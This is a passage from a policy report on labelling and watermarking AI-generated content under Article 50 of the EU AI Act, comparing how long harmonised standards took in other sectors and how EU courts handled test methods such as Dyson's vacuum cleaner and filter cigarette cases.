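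Lower perceived accuracy does not necessarily make a message less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases the finding in its title on an experiment with 1,601 Americans. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or moral transgression. The video still influenced people who had received an explicit warning that it was fake.

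Unlabelled content is the more serious problem because the AI Act leaves so much AI-generated content unlabelled. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues removed the label from some AI images, participants believed more of the false claims that came with them. Earlier research on credibility warnings found a similar effect even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Telling the public that Article 50 exempts private users may therefore not be enough to prevent this effect.

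Unlabelled deepfakes are common. Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes in posts about subjects such as war, disasters and politicians, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The sample is small, and the other 29 did not necessarily break the AI Act, because they may have been posted by private users, who are exempt. But viewers cannot use a missing label to tell an exempt deepfake from a real recording, since neither has to be labelled.

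A better icon would not solve this, but a standard could measure it. The imitation feed in the video test could include unlabelled photographs and deepfakes, and the laboratory could compare how many of them people believed with and without the labelled video nearby. More detailed labels might also help people interpret what they see. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports an experiment with 105 participants in which more detailed labels seemed more transparent and did not reduce engagement with the images. This supports the Code's optional second layer of information, but it does not show that people understood the images better.

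### Judgements that resist a fixed test

All these tests assume that somebody has already decided that the content needs a label. To make that decision for 500 posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues turned the Commission's definition of a deepfake into detailed instructions, which they revised several times. Even so, pairs of researchers initially agreed on only 84% of posts, with a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a post realistically imitated a genuine recording, kappa was 0.55. Some disagreements were simple errors. A standard with many worked examples could reduce the others but not eliminate them, because the answer also depends on the audience and the setting.

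Satire is even harder to standardise. Suppose the agency's picture shows the two footballers, famous rivals, knitting each other scarves. If the picture is evidently creative or satirical, the agency may put the label beside it. The European Commission considers style, context and audience expectations, and excludes exclusively commercial content, though it accepts that some advertisements qualify. A survey might show that 85% of adults get the joke but only half of ten-year-olds do. A standard could specify how to run the survey, but a technical committee has no special competence to decide how many people may miss the joke, because that is a question of free expression and protection from deception.

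Editorial review is hard to verify because it leaves few traces. The exception requires somebody with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of an AI-written text, so a quick approval is not enough. Under the Code, signatories without established media procedures must name the person responsible and describe their staff and process, but they do not have to document the review of each text. An inspector can therefore confirm that a website has an editor and a policy, but not necessarily that the editor read a particular article.

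A standard could require editors to approve a specific version of a text and store its hash. Comparing the hash with the published text would expose later changes, which matter because the exception lapses if AI substantially alters an approved text. A matching hash would not prove that the editor had checked anything. A publisher could test its editors' checking by planting twenty factual errors in drafts and counting how many they catch. Catching only two would clearly show that the review was superficial, while catching nineteen would give an authority good evidence that the process works. The authority would still have to judge a disputed article individually.

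## How long harmonised standards took in other sectors, and in what form they were accepted

Even a good test for watermarks or labels would have to pass through the European standards system before it became a harmonised standard. Experience with other product laws shows how long that can take and what the Commission accepts.

| Law and standards | Request | Duties began | First citation | Restrictions | What firms did meanwhile |
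|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment cybersecurity (EN 18031) | 5 August 2022 | 1 August 2025, postponed from 1 August 2024 | 30 January 2025 | On passwords, parental control, updates and explanatory text | Prepared early or went to a notified body |
| Medical devices | 14 April 2021 | 26 May 2021 | 19 July 2021 | None in the list | Used uncited standards as evidence of good practice |
| Construction products | 1990s, under an earlier directive | 1 July 2013 | Carried over from the earlier directive | Almost no new citations after March 2019 | Used old editions or sought individual assessments |
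| Public-sector websites and apps (EN 301 549) | 27 April 2017 | 23 September 2019 for new websites | 21 December 2018 | None | Used a 2015 edition named in the directive |
| Cyber Resilience Act | February 2025 | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most duties | None announced when the first standard came out in November 2026 | None yet | Worked from guidance and drafts |

Where the dates are known, the time between request and first citation ranges from three to thirty months. The three-month figure for medical devices is misleading because the Commission first cited only five of the more than two hundred standards it had requested, many of which were revisions of existing texts.

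### Radio equipment: a postponed law and a restricted citation

In October 2021, the Commission activated cybersecurity requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive for internet-connected devices such as baby monitors and smartwatches. Nine months later it requested standards, with a deadline of 30 September 2023. CEN and CENELEC had never written harmonised standards on these subjects, and they asked for at least nine more months. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) postponed the start of the requirements by a year. The Commission reasoned that, although the standards were voluntary, complying without them would be "very cumbersome".

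The memorandum to the draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023* (2023), records mixed views in 45 responses, 36 of them from industry. Some respondents worried about insecure devices already on sale, others wanted a longer delay, and some laboratories said they were ready to test. The Commission replied that manufacturers were free to comply early. According to a checklist from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notified bodies could also issue certificates before August 2025, though these took legal effect only when the duties began.

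The Commission cited the three parts of EN 18031 six months after the original start date and six months before the new one. It attached restrictions, which *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) sets out with reasons:

- The sections called "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption of conformity, because they contain no specifications.
- A device loses the presumption if its maker uses an option in the standard that lets people go without a password.
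- Toys and childcare equipment lose it if the chosen access control does not ensure control by a parent or guardian. The standard had offered several methods "or others", and some of them might not allow this.
- For equipment that handles money, the Commission excluded the criteria for secure updates altogether. They listed several methods, none of which it considered sufficient alone.

If a company makes a baby monitor that requires parents to set a password, the password restriction has no effect, as the Spanish Ministry for Digital Transformation confirms in its guide to the standard. If parents can skip the password, the company must show compliance without the presumption of conformity and involve a notified body. The maker of a payment device cannot avoid the restriction on updates in a similar way, because that restriction holds however the maker applies the criteria.

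This was fairly sensible, since the Commission could have sent the whole text back to the committee but instead let manufacturers use the sound clauses and withheld legal effect from the weak ones. However, the standards may not be in use for long. In December 2025, Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) reported on the repeal of the regulation that activated the requirements. If the Cyber Resilience Act takes over in December 2027, EN 18031 will have supported binding duties for about 28 months, slightly less than the time from request to citation.

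### Medical devices: none at the start, 65 after five years

When the Medical Devices Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, the Commission had cited no standards under it. CEN and CENELEC had refused a request for standards in 2020, and the Commission issued a new one only six weeks before the start date, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2078* (2025). The Commission cited the first five standards that July.

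The consolidated list in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) grew slowly at first, from 16 standards in May 2022 to 17 in July 2023 and 32 in April 2025. Growth then sped up. Casus Consulting (2026) counted 48 of 277 requested standards (17%) in January 2026, and MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) gives 65 in July. More than half of those 65 had therefore been on the list for less than fifteen months. If the number requested was still 277, the Commission had cited just under a quarter of them after five years.

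Some of the gaps were in basic subjects. EN 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, dates from 2006. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) first cited it under the new regulation in June 2026, together with a 2024 amendment. Other references soon became outdated. The Commission added the 2020 standard on clinical investigations in January 2026, but by July it had drafted a decision to delete that edition because a revised one existed (European Commission, 2026).

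Manufacturers kept selling devices, using uncited standards as evidence of good practice, but they had to persuade a notified body or an authority that these standards were adequate. Most higher-risk devices need a notified body's assessment anyway, so the main benefit of a cited standard is that manufacturers do not have to argue that it is adequate. A provider that relies on a marking standard under Article 50(2) would be in a similar position, except that no notified body would be involved.

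The same decision of June 2026 also cites an amended standard that makes a small change to labels, replacing the "EC REP" symbol for a manufacturer's European representative. Manufacturers have until June 2031 to switch because redesigning labels is expensive. Replacing an AI icon on a website would be much easier, but a publisher that prints the icon on packaging might ask for a similar transition.

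### Construction products: why citations almost stopped

Citation has a stronger effect in construction than in most other sectors. Under the Construction Products Regulation of 2011, a manufacturer of cement or any other product covered by a cited standard must use that standard to declare the product's performance and attach the CE mark. For products such as baby monitors, using a cited standard makes compliance easier but is not required.

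After a small batch in March 2019, the Commission cited almost no new standards under that regulation, although CEN kept revising existing ones. This was largely because many of the Commission's requests for standards dated from the 1990s and belonged to an earlier directive, while committees had since added product characteristics, performance classes and thresholds that the requests did not clearly cover. After the *James Elliott* ruling of 2016 confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law, the Commission checked new texts more strictly and was reluctant to make a clause compulsory if it had never asked for it.

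Manufacturers therefore had to keep using old editions even when CEN had published better ones. In 2021, for instance, CEN published EN 197-5, which covers cements with less clinker, the ingredient that causes most of cement's carbon emissions. Because the standard was not cited, producers could not use it for CE marking and had to rely on individual technical assessments or national approvals.

A new regulation, in force since January 2025, gives the Commission more power to write technical specifications itself if standards fail. To end the halt, the Commission has also restarted the procedure from the beginning, issuing new requests for one product family after another. CEN's report for 2025 lists requests on precast concrete, structural metal products, and cement and lime.

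### Digital accessibility: a consortium's guidelines in a European standard

The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 requires public bodies to make their websites and apps usable by people with disabilities. Like Article 50(2), it states its requirements briefly, saying that content must be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". The technical detail comes mainly from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an industry and research group that maintains many of the web's technical specifications, wrote these guidelines outside the European standards system.

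EN 301 549 incorporates these guidelines by reference. For example, WCAG criterion 1.4.3 sets a minimum contrast of 4.5:1 for ordinary text, and clause 9.1.4.3 of EN 301 549 requires web pages to meet this criterion. The clause number is the WCAG number with a 9 in front. Corresponding clauses adapt the criteria to documents and software.

An annex sets out a check for each clause. The check for text contrast applies only to web pages. The assessor inspects the page against the WCAG criterion and records a pass or a fail. Another annex links each clause to the directive, so a town council can see which legal requirement its contrast check supports. WCAG had already set the contrast ratio at 4.5:1, so the European committee mostly had to settle where that figure applied and how an assessor should reach a verdict. The committee also added requirements that WCAG doesn't cover, such as real-time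 text in calls.

This arrangement could be very quick. The W3C published WCAG 2.1 in June 2018, a new edition of EN 301 549 followed in August, and the Commission cited it in December. But the speed depended on earlier work. The Commission had first asked for an accessibility standard for public procurement in 2005, and the first edition appeared only in 2014.

Until the Commission cited a harmonised standard, the directive also gave a presumption of conformity to websites that met the relevant parts of the 2015 edition of EN 301 549, which the legislators had named in the law. Legislators could in principle do the same for marking by amending the AI Act, but only once a suitable document existed.

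Later updates took longer. The W3C published WCAG 2.2 in October 2023, and two years later the cited edition of EN 301 549 still used WCAG 2.1. The European Accessibility Act, which covers private products and services such as e-books and online shops, began to apply in June 2025 without a cited standard of its own.

A harmonised standard could reference C2PA as EN 301 549 references WCAG. For example, a clause might require every image that a system generates to carry a valid record under a specified version of C2PA, with a source-type code for AI. An annex would name the validator, the number of test images and the result that counts as a failure. The standard could also require the independent time-stamp that C2PA only recommends, just as EN 301 549 goes beyond WCAG. Naming one version would make the test repeatable, but the reference would go out of date sooner than one to WCAG, because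 C2PA has released new versions much more often than the W3C has revised WCAG.

The accessibility precedent applies well to signed metadata but poorly to watermarks, which have no equivalent of WCAG because none of the proposed tests is widely adopted.

### The Cyber Resilience Act in December 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act extends cybersecurity duties to most products with software or a network connection. The Commission requested harmonised standards early, in February 2025, about 34 months before most of the duties begin.

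The schedule is still tight. CEN and CENELEC count 41 topics under the request, some of which they share with ETSI. According to the CRA Guide, the original deadlines were 30 August 2026 for a standard on handling vulnerabilities, 30 October 2026 for 26 product-specific standards, and 30 October 2027 for the remaining general standards. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft amendment in July 2026 that would push the 2026 deadlines back by two months. The start dates in the CRA itself stayed the same.

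The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the request. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it is a set of general principles, and more than 30 further standards are in preparation. A maker of smart locks can use it to organise its design process, but must wait for more specific standards to learn what a lock has to withstand. ETSI had 17 of the product-specific drafts in its approval procedure, which was due to end between mid-September and mid-November, according to ERP Today's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

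The Commission's announcement of the first standard does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, and delivering a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Where the CRA stands today*). Manufacturers do have more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance from July 2026, which Jones Day expects authorities and notified bodies to consult (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September, before any of the requested standards existed.

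### What the record predicts for marking

Providers will almost certainly work without a harmonised marking standard for well over a year after the marking duty began in August 2026. No request for such a standard was known by December 2026. If the Commission issued a request in January 2027 and the work went as quickly as it did for EN 301 549, it would cite a standard in September 2028. At the pace of EN 18031, it would do so in July 2029. The earlier date might be possible for signed metadata because a specification exists. The later date seems more realistic for watermarks, and even that may be optimistic, since the Commission's average for developing a standard is six years.

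Vague clauses are also likely to cause trouble. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it would check AI standards against an existing list of criteria. Under these criteria, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources. When officials reviewed the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

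A marking standard copied from the Code would conflict with several of these criteria, since the Code sets no error limits and lets providers choose which attacks to test against. The Code's measure on staff training concerns the company, so it probably belongs elsewhere. The radio case suggests that the Commission might still cite such a standard but exclude the open-ended parts. This prediction is fairly strong, because the criteria apply to AI standards generally and EN 18031 failed on very similar clauses.

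Adopting an international standard might not avoid the problem. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, unsuitable for the quality management duty in Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aim differed from the AI Act's. An ISO version of C2PA would conflict less, since a signature means the same thing in both settings, but it would still need European clauses on what providers must sign.

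Assessment bottlenecks are harder to predict, and the evidence for a serious one in marking is moderate at best. The medical device list grew slowly partly because so many standards had to be revised and assessed. Under the companion law on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, the Commission had cited 23 of 49 requested standards (47%) by January 2026, a much higher share than for medical devices. Marking might need only two or three standards, and the AI Office assesses AI standards itself, but it would be assessing the high-risk standards at the same time. A lawsuit by ISO and IEC over public access to their standards could also delay any standard based on their texts. Casus Consulting reports that the Commission had indicated it would prioritise purely European standards during the dispute, although the Commission later cited more standards based on ISO and IEC texts.

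Past cases give little reason to expect another postponement. The Commission delayed the radio duties for lack of standards, and the legislators did the same for high-risk AI, but both acted before the duties began. Article 50 already applies, and the extra time for older systems has run out. The Cyber Resilience Act also shows that the Commission can move the deadlines for standards without changing the law. A company that put off marking its images in the hope of a delay would probably not get one.

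**Reliance on interim documents** has already begun. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to cover gaps left by late AI standards, and that it was not then planning common specifications. For marking, the Code and the Guidelines cover the gap, and will probably do so until at least 2028. They could become outdated before anything replaces them, as the old construction standards did. The risk is smaller than in construction, because the Commission can revise the Code more easily than a construction manufacturer can avoid an outdated standard that is still cited.

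### Where the comparison fails

All five laws either gave manufacturers a clear legal benefit for following a cited standard or, in construction, required them to follow it. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to send experts to the committees and to press the Commission when citations were late. Article 40 provides no such benefit for marking, so companies may put less effort into a marking standard and the Commission may see less reason to request one. The timetable could therefore be longer than the other sectors suggest.

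However, providers could use a marking standard as evidence of the state of the art before it is cited in the Official Journal. A restriction published there removes the presumption of conformity for the baby monitor, but for a watermark it would mainly signal to authorities that the Commission considers a clause weak.

The larger difference is the pace of technical change. The Commission could still cite an electrical safety standard from 2006 twenty years later because the dangers of electric shock had changed little, whereas a new attack on watermarks can appear at any time. Cybersecurity is the closest comparison because attackers adapt there too, but EN 18031 mostly requires protective mechanisms, such as passwords and secure updates, that remain useful against many attacks. A watermark test depends much more on which alterations it lists. Labels and signed metadata change more slowly,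 so the experience of other sectors is a better guide for them than for watermarks.

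## How test methods and standards fared in court

A court can reject a test method even after every committee has approved it. In one case, EU judges struck down an entire labelling scheme because laboratories tested the products in unrealistic conditions. Two EU courts hear such cases. The General Court decides most challenges that companies bring against the Commission, and the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) hears appeals and answers questions from national courts.

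### Vacuum cleaners tested without dust

From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU needed a label grading their energy efficiency. The Commission had set the rules in a 2013 regulation, using powers from a directive that aimed to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use". Laboratories tested each machine with an empty dust container.

Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that a machine can lose suction and use more energy as it fills up. It said the test used for energy labels hid this from buyers and gave manufacturers no reason to fix it. In October 2013, Dyson asked the EU General Court to annul the energy labelling regulation, but the court initially ruled against it. According to the court's press release, *Dyson’s action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015), the company had not shown that a more reliable, accurate and reproducible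 test existed.

In 2017, the CJEU set aside the main part of that ruling. The General Court had treated the case as a dispute over how well the Commission used its discretion, but Dyson had argued that the Commission had no power to choose such a test.

The General Court then annulled the regulation in *Dyson v Commission* (2018). It derived two conditions from the CJEU's ruling. The test had to be as close as possible to actual use, which meant filling the container to some level, and its results had to be scientifically valid and accurate. The test failed the first condition, so the court did not examine the second.

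The Commission had argued, citing CENELEC studies, that only tests with an empty container gave comparable results in different laboratories. Dyson replied that trials in several laboratories had confirmed a method with dust. The judges did not need to settle this. They wrote that the Commission could have proposed a change to the directive if no valid test with dust existed.

They also refused to remove only the test, because all the information on the label depended on it. As ProductIP's *Vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately* noted, vacuum cleaners could not have an energy label again until the Commission adopted a new regulation. Dyson later sued the Commission for damages and lost.

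### The same flaw in a watermark test

Suppose the Commission used its power under Article 50(7) to impose a watermark test that covered only unedited pictures. Two providers' detectors each find the mark in 98% of these. After people send the pictures through a messaging app, one detector still finds the mark in 95% of them and the other in only 40%. Both providers pass the test, so the one with the better watermark is in much the same position as Dyson.

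Binding rules of this kind would closely parallel those in *Dyson*. Article 50(2) requires marks to be robust, and the Commission interprets robustness as including accuracy after common alterations, so a test without alterations would ignore a quality that the legislators required. Regulators might still be drawn to such a test because unedited files give more reproducible results, as empty containers did in the vacuum cleaner tests. After *Dyson*, reproducibility alone is a poor defence. The provider with the better watermark might not even have to propose a better test, because the General Court annulled the vacuum cleaner regulation without deciding whether one existed.

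The parallel is weaker if the test includes some alterations. The dust container was completely empty, which made the case simple. A provider that argued the Commission's chosen crop was too mild would be challenging a technical judgement, and courts usually give the Commission wide discretion on such judgements.

The words "as far as this is technically feasible" would help the Commission only to a limited extent because, read strictly, they qualify what providers must achieve, not how laboratories measure it.

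The main difference from the Dyson case is legal form, because Dyson challenged a binding regulation and no binding watermark test exists. The Code's robustness tests also include edited content, so they avoid the flaw at issue in that case. If a voluntary standard tested only unedited content, an authority could disregard it and rely on its own measurements without waiting for a court to annul it.

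### Cigarettes with open filter holes

A test is much harder to challenge in court if legislators wrote it into the law. The Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The ISO test leaves these holes open, but smokers tend to cover them with their fingers, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Ruling Could Impact EU Smoke Measurement* (2022). DutchNews (2022) reported that when the Dutch public health institute RIVM covered the holes, it measured up to 26 times the permitted amount of tar.

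In 2018, the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, asked the national product safety authority to make sure filter cigarettes met the limits. The authority refused, and the dispute reached a court in Rotterdam, which asked the CJEU whether the ISO method was valid and binding.

The CJEU ruled that the cigarette test method was valid and bound manufacturers, as summarised in its *Filter cigarettes* (2022). But the method did not bind the general public, including health campaigners, because the Official Journal had never published it.

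The Rotterdam court interpreted this in the foundation's favour. It ruled that the ISO method was not enforceable against the foundation and was inconsistent with the directive, because the method took too little account of partly blocked filters. The case went to a Dutch appeal court, where several tobacco companies supported the authority, and that court referred further questions to the CJEU.

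The second ruling, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), came on 21 April. The CJEU held that access to the ISO standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". However, the foundation had already seen the official text, so it could not insist on a measurement method that covered the holes merely because the Official Journal had not published the standards. The CJEU left the Dutch court to decide the dispute itself.

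The two cases ended differently largely because of who had chosen the test. The Commission chose to test with an empty container, and the judges could check that choice against the directive. For cigarettes, the directive itself prescribed the ISO method, so the judges could only review that provision against higher law, such as the EU treaties and fundamental rights. If legislators wrote a weak watermark test into the AI Act, it would probably be similarly hard to remove.

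Article 50 currently prescribes no test. If a university finds that a watermark disappears after a screenshot, it can take its results to an authority, and the provider cannot dismiss them simply because the university used the wrong method. A compulsory test would make providers' results easier to compare, but outsiders could lose the freedom to challenge providers with results from their own methods.

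### A cracked building and the legal status of standards

EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction* describes a building put up in Ireland in 2005. The material under its floors was so poor that the building cracked, and repairs cost the builder €1.6 million. The builder sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. According to RENFORCE Blog (2017), the contract required the material to meet an Irish standard based on a European harmonised standard. The Irish Supreme Court was unsure of the legal nature of such standards and asked whether the CJEU could interpret one.

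The CJEU held in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and gives it legal effect by citing it. The CJEU also held that, in a dispute over a private contract, the Irish court did not have to use the standard's test methods to establish whether the aggregate supplied met the contract. If an advertising agency bought an image generator whose watermarks were supposed to meet a European standard, a court could probably also consider evidence from outside the standard's own test.

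Lawyers disagree about how far the James Elliott ruling goes. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP’s ‘European Standards’ Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, took it as a warning that the CJEU would more actively assess whether standards are lawful. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, also expected courts to become more involved in standardisation. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues instead that standards are "part of Union law" only for answering national courts' questions.

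This narrow reading is hard to reconcile with a 2024 judgment. There, the CJEU again called harmonised standards part of EU law, although the case, a dispute over access to documents, had not come from a national court. Even the wider reading does not let judges annul a standard, because the EU treaties allow them to annul acts of EU institutions and bodies, and CEN is a private association. A challenger would have to contest an act of the Commission, most obviously its decision to cite the standard.

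A marking standard would be a borderline case. If the Commission requested and cited one, it would differ from the standard in *James Elliott* only in giving no presumption of conformity. The CJEU might consider the Commission's involvement enough to make the standard part of EU law, but this is far from certain. A standard that CEN wrote on its own initiative would probably not count as EU law.

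### Who may read a standard for free

The case behind the 2024 judgment began in 2018, when two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards supporting EU laws on toys and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

On appeal, the CJEU ruled for the campaigners in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law and people must have free access to the law.

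Euronews (2024) reported that CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment did not call their copyright into question, while the campaigners' lawyers said it would require "a full reset" of European standardisation. CEN and CENELEC seem to be right about the law, since the CJEU ordered disclosure without ruling on whether copyright exists. A person who obtains a standard from the Commission can therefore read it but may not be free to republish it. The lawyers had a point about money, though, because standards bodies earn part of their income by selling texts that people could now request for free.

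*Harmonized Standards in the Public Domain* argues that the CJEU's judgment interpreted the public interest too permissively, departed from the court's earlier case law and raised competition concerns.

It is doubtful whether the judgment would cover a marking standard. LexisNexis' *CJEU* (2024) finds a clear public interest in disclosure where standards are mandatory or create a presumption of conformity, and Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money* also ties the decision to standards that create this presumption. A marking standard would be voluntary and would not create one. The Commission might therefore refuse to release it, and a journalist who wanted to know how much cropping a watermark must survive might have to buy a copy. She could argue that the public has the same interest in reading the standard because authorities use it to judge what Article 50(2) requires. That seems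 a good argument, but no EU court is known to have ruled on it.

The legal position would be clearer if the Commission made the test compulsory in common rules under Article 50(7). If the Commission copied the test into those rules, the Official Journal would publish it. If the rules only referred to a standard, the cigarette ruling of April 2026 would support free access to that standard. Laboratories could still keep some test pictures secret if they were not part of the standard.

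### ISO and IEC against the Commission

In September 2024, the Commission decided to release international standards from ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, to people who had requested them. In December, the two organisations asked the EU General Court to annul that decision. The court's official notice of the case, *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), lists their arguments. They say that the 2024 judgment covered only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission failed to consult them and offered no fair compensation. They also object that the Commission would give copies to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

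Bertuzzi (2024) warned in *Companies to face uncertainty as EU standard-setting system creaks* that the lawsuit made it less certain whether companies could rely on officially recognised standards. No judgment in the case was known by early December 2026.

The cigarette ruling probably strengthens the Commission's position on access. The CJEU's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026) states that the public interest in disclosing mandatory ISO standards must prevail over the standards body's intellectual property rights. But most harmonised standards are voluntary, so ISO and IEC can still argue that their case is different. The ruling may also help them obtain money, because it requires the EU to bear the cost of free access, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standards (CJEU, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026).

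Clarke-Williams (2026) wrote in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that ISO might have to open many of its standards to the public. CEN and CENELEC (2026) still welcomed the ruling because the CJEU had again left copyright untouched.

The practical disagreement is narrower than one would expect from the lawsuits, and the harder problem is who will pay for free access. In their response to the EU's Single Market Strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) discussed "free readability" alongside the protection of copyright. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society, reports that Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that the reform of the standardisation system would implement the CJEU's rulings on free access. The October 2026 proposal that Adach discusses also covers the accessibility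 of standards.

A committee working on signed metadata could avoid much of this dispute by referring directly to C2PA's own specification, which is already free to read. If the committee instead built its standard on ISO 22144, the planned ISO version of C2PA, public access could depend on the outcome of the ISO and IEC case.

### Who could challenge a marking test

The table shows the main ways a marking test could come before a court. It is partly a prediction, because it applies the general rules of the EU treaties to documents that no court is known to have reviewed.

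| Target | Likely challenger | Likely argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules under Article 50(7) | A provider or a member state | The test leaves out a quality that the AI Act requires | A deadline of about two months for a direct action |
| Citation of a marking standard | A member state, possibly a provider | The standard falls short of the law | Without a presumption, the citation may have no legal effect to annul |
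| A standard without citation | A company in a dispute over a fine or contract | The test is outdated or unsuitable for its content | No direct action, because a private body wrote it |
| The Guidelines | A company or group in a national case | The Commission misread Article 50 | They are not binding |
| The Code | A company in a dispute over a fine | Its measures go beyond the Act or fall short of it | It is voluntary, and independent experts wrote it |
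| A fine or order | The company concerned | The authority's test was unreliable or its demands were not feasible | The authority must act first |
| An authority's refusal to act | A campaign group or another complainant | The authority ignored good evidence | National rules differ on who may sue |

Dyson also argued unequal treatment, but the General Court annulled the regulation without ruling on that argument. A provider that has to add watermarks to finished pictures could make the same argument against a test that only watermarks built in during generation can pass. The Commission would have a reasonable answer if the test reflected what people actually do to pictures.

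The Code would be hard to challenge directly, because a court can annul only acts with binding legal effects, and companies can decline to sign the Code. The Commission's decision that the Code is adequate is a better target, since signatories' supervisory benefits depend on it. A competitor would still have to show that the decision changed its own legal position, and the deadline for a direct action has almost certainly passed.

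The CJEU can still review some non-binding documents. In a 2021 case brought by the French Banking Federation, it held that nobody could seek the annulment of an EU agency's non-binding guidelines, but that it could examine their validity if a national court asked it to. The Commission's Guidelines on Article 50 could plausibly reach the CJEU this way. The argument is weaker for the Code, because its drafters were not acting as an EU institution. Even so, a national court could ask the CJEU what Article 50(2) means, and the answer might contradict the Code.

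A watermark test is most likely to reach a court through a dispute over a fine. If the AI Office fined an image provider over a weak watermark, the provider could appeal to the EU courts and argue that the office's test was unreliable or that no available watermark would have done better. An advertising agency fined over its label would instead challenge the fine in a national court, which could refer questions to the CJEU.

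Like the Dutch foundation, a campaign group could complain to a national authority and sue if the authority refused to act. This would be much harder against the AI Office, because the EU courts rarely let complainants force the Commission to take action against someone else.

All these routes are slow. Dyson waited five years for the annulment, and the foundation waited almost eight years between its first request and the CJEU's second ruling. A watermark test could be obsolete before a court rules, so a provider or campaign group that objects to a test would usually do better to change it while the committee is still drafting it.

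## Who gains influence over the standards

Anyone who wants to change a marking test while a committee is drafting it needs access to that committee. No committee was known to be writing such a test by December 2026, so JTC 21 and C2PA are the closest guides to who would take part.

The Commission decides early on which standards body to ask. Companies can join ETSI directly, whereas the members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies. The Commission sent its AI request only to CEN and CENELEC. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the Commission left out ETSI because it believed US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. A request on signed metadata could still go to ETSI, which already writes Europe's standards for electronic signatures.

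### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members. It added a few names from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143 people.

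| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for US ones. Most European companies had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

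The count is incomplete, since the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership but saw no reason to expect a bias in who reported theirs. That seems optimistic, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise a committee seat than a civil servant does.

The Commission has described the balance between industry and other experts in two ways. In January 2025, it acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* that industry made up the majority. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

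Both figures could be right, because Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies together with corporations to reach its 55% majority, while a self-employed consultant might have answered the survey as an independent. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

A headcount is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

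### How one company can have several voices

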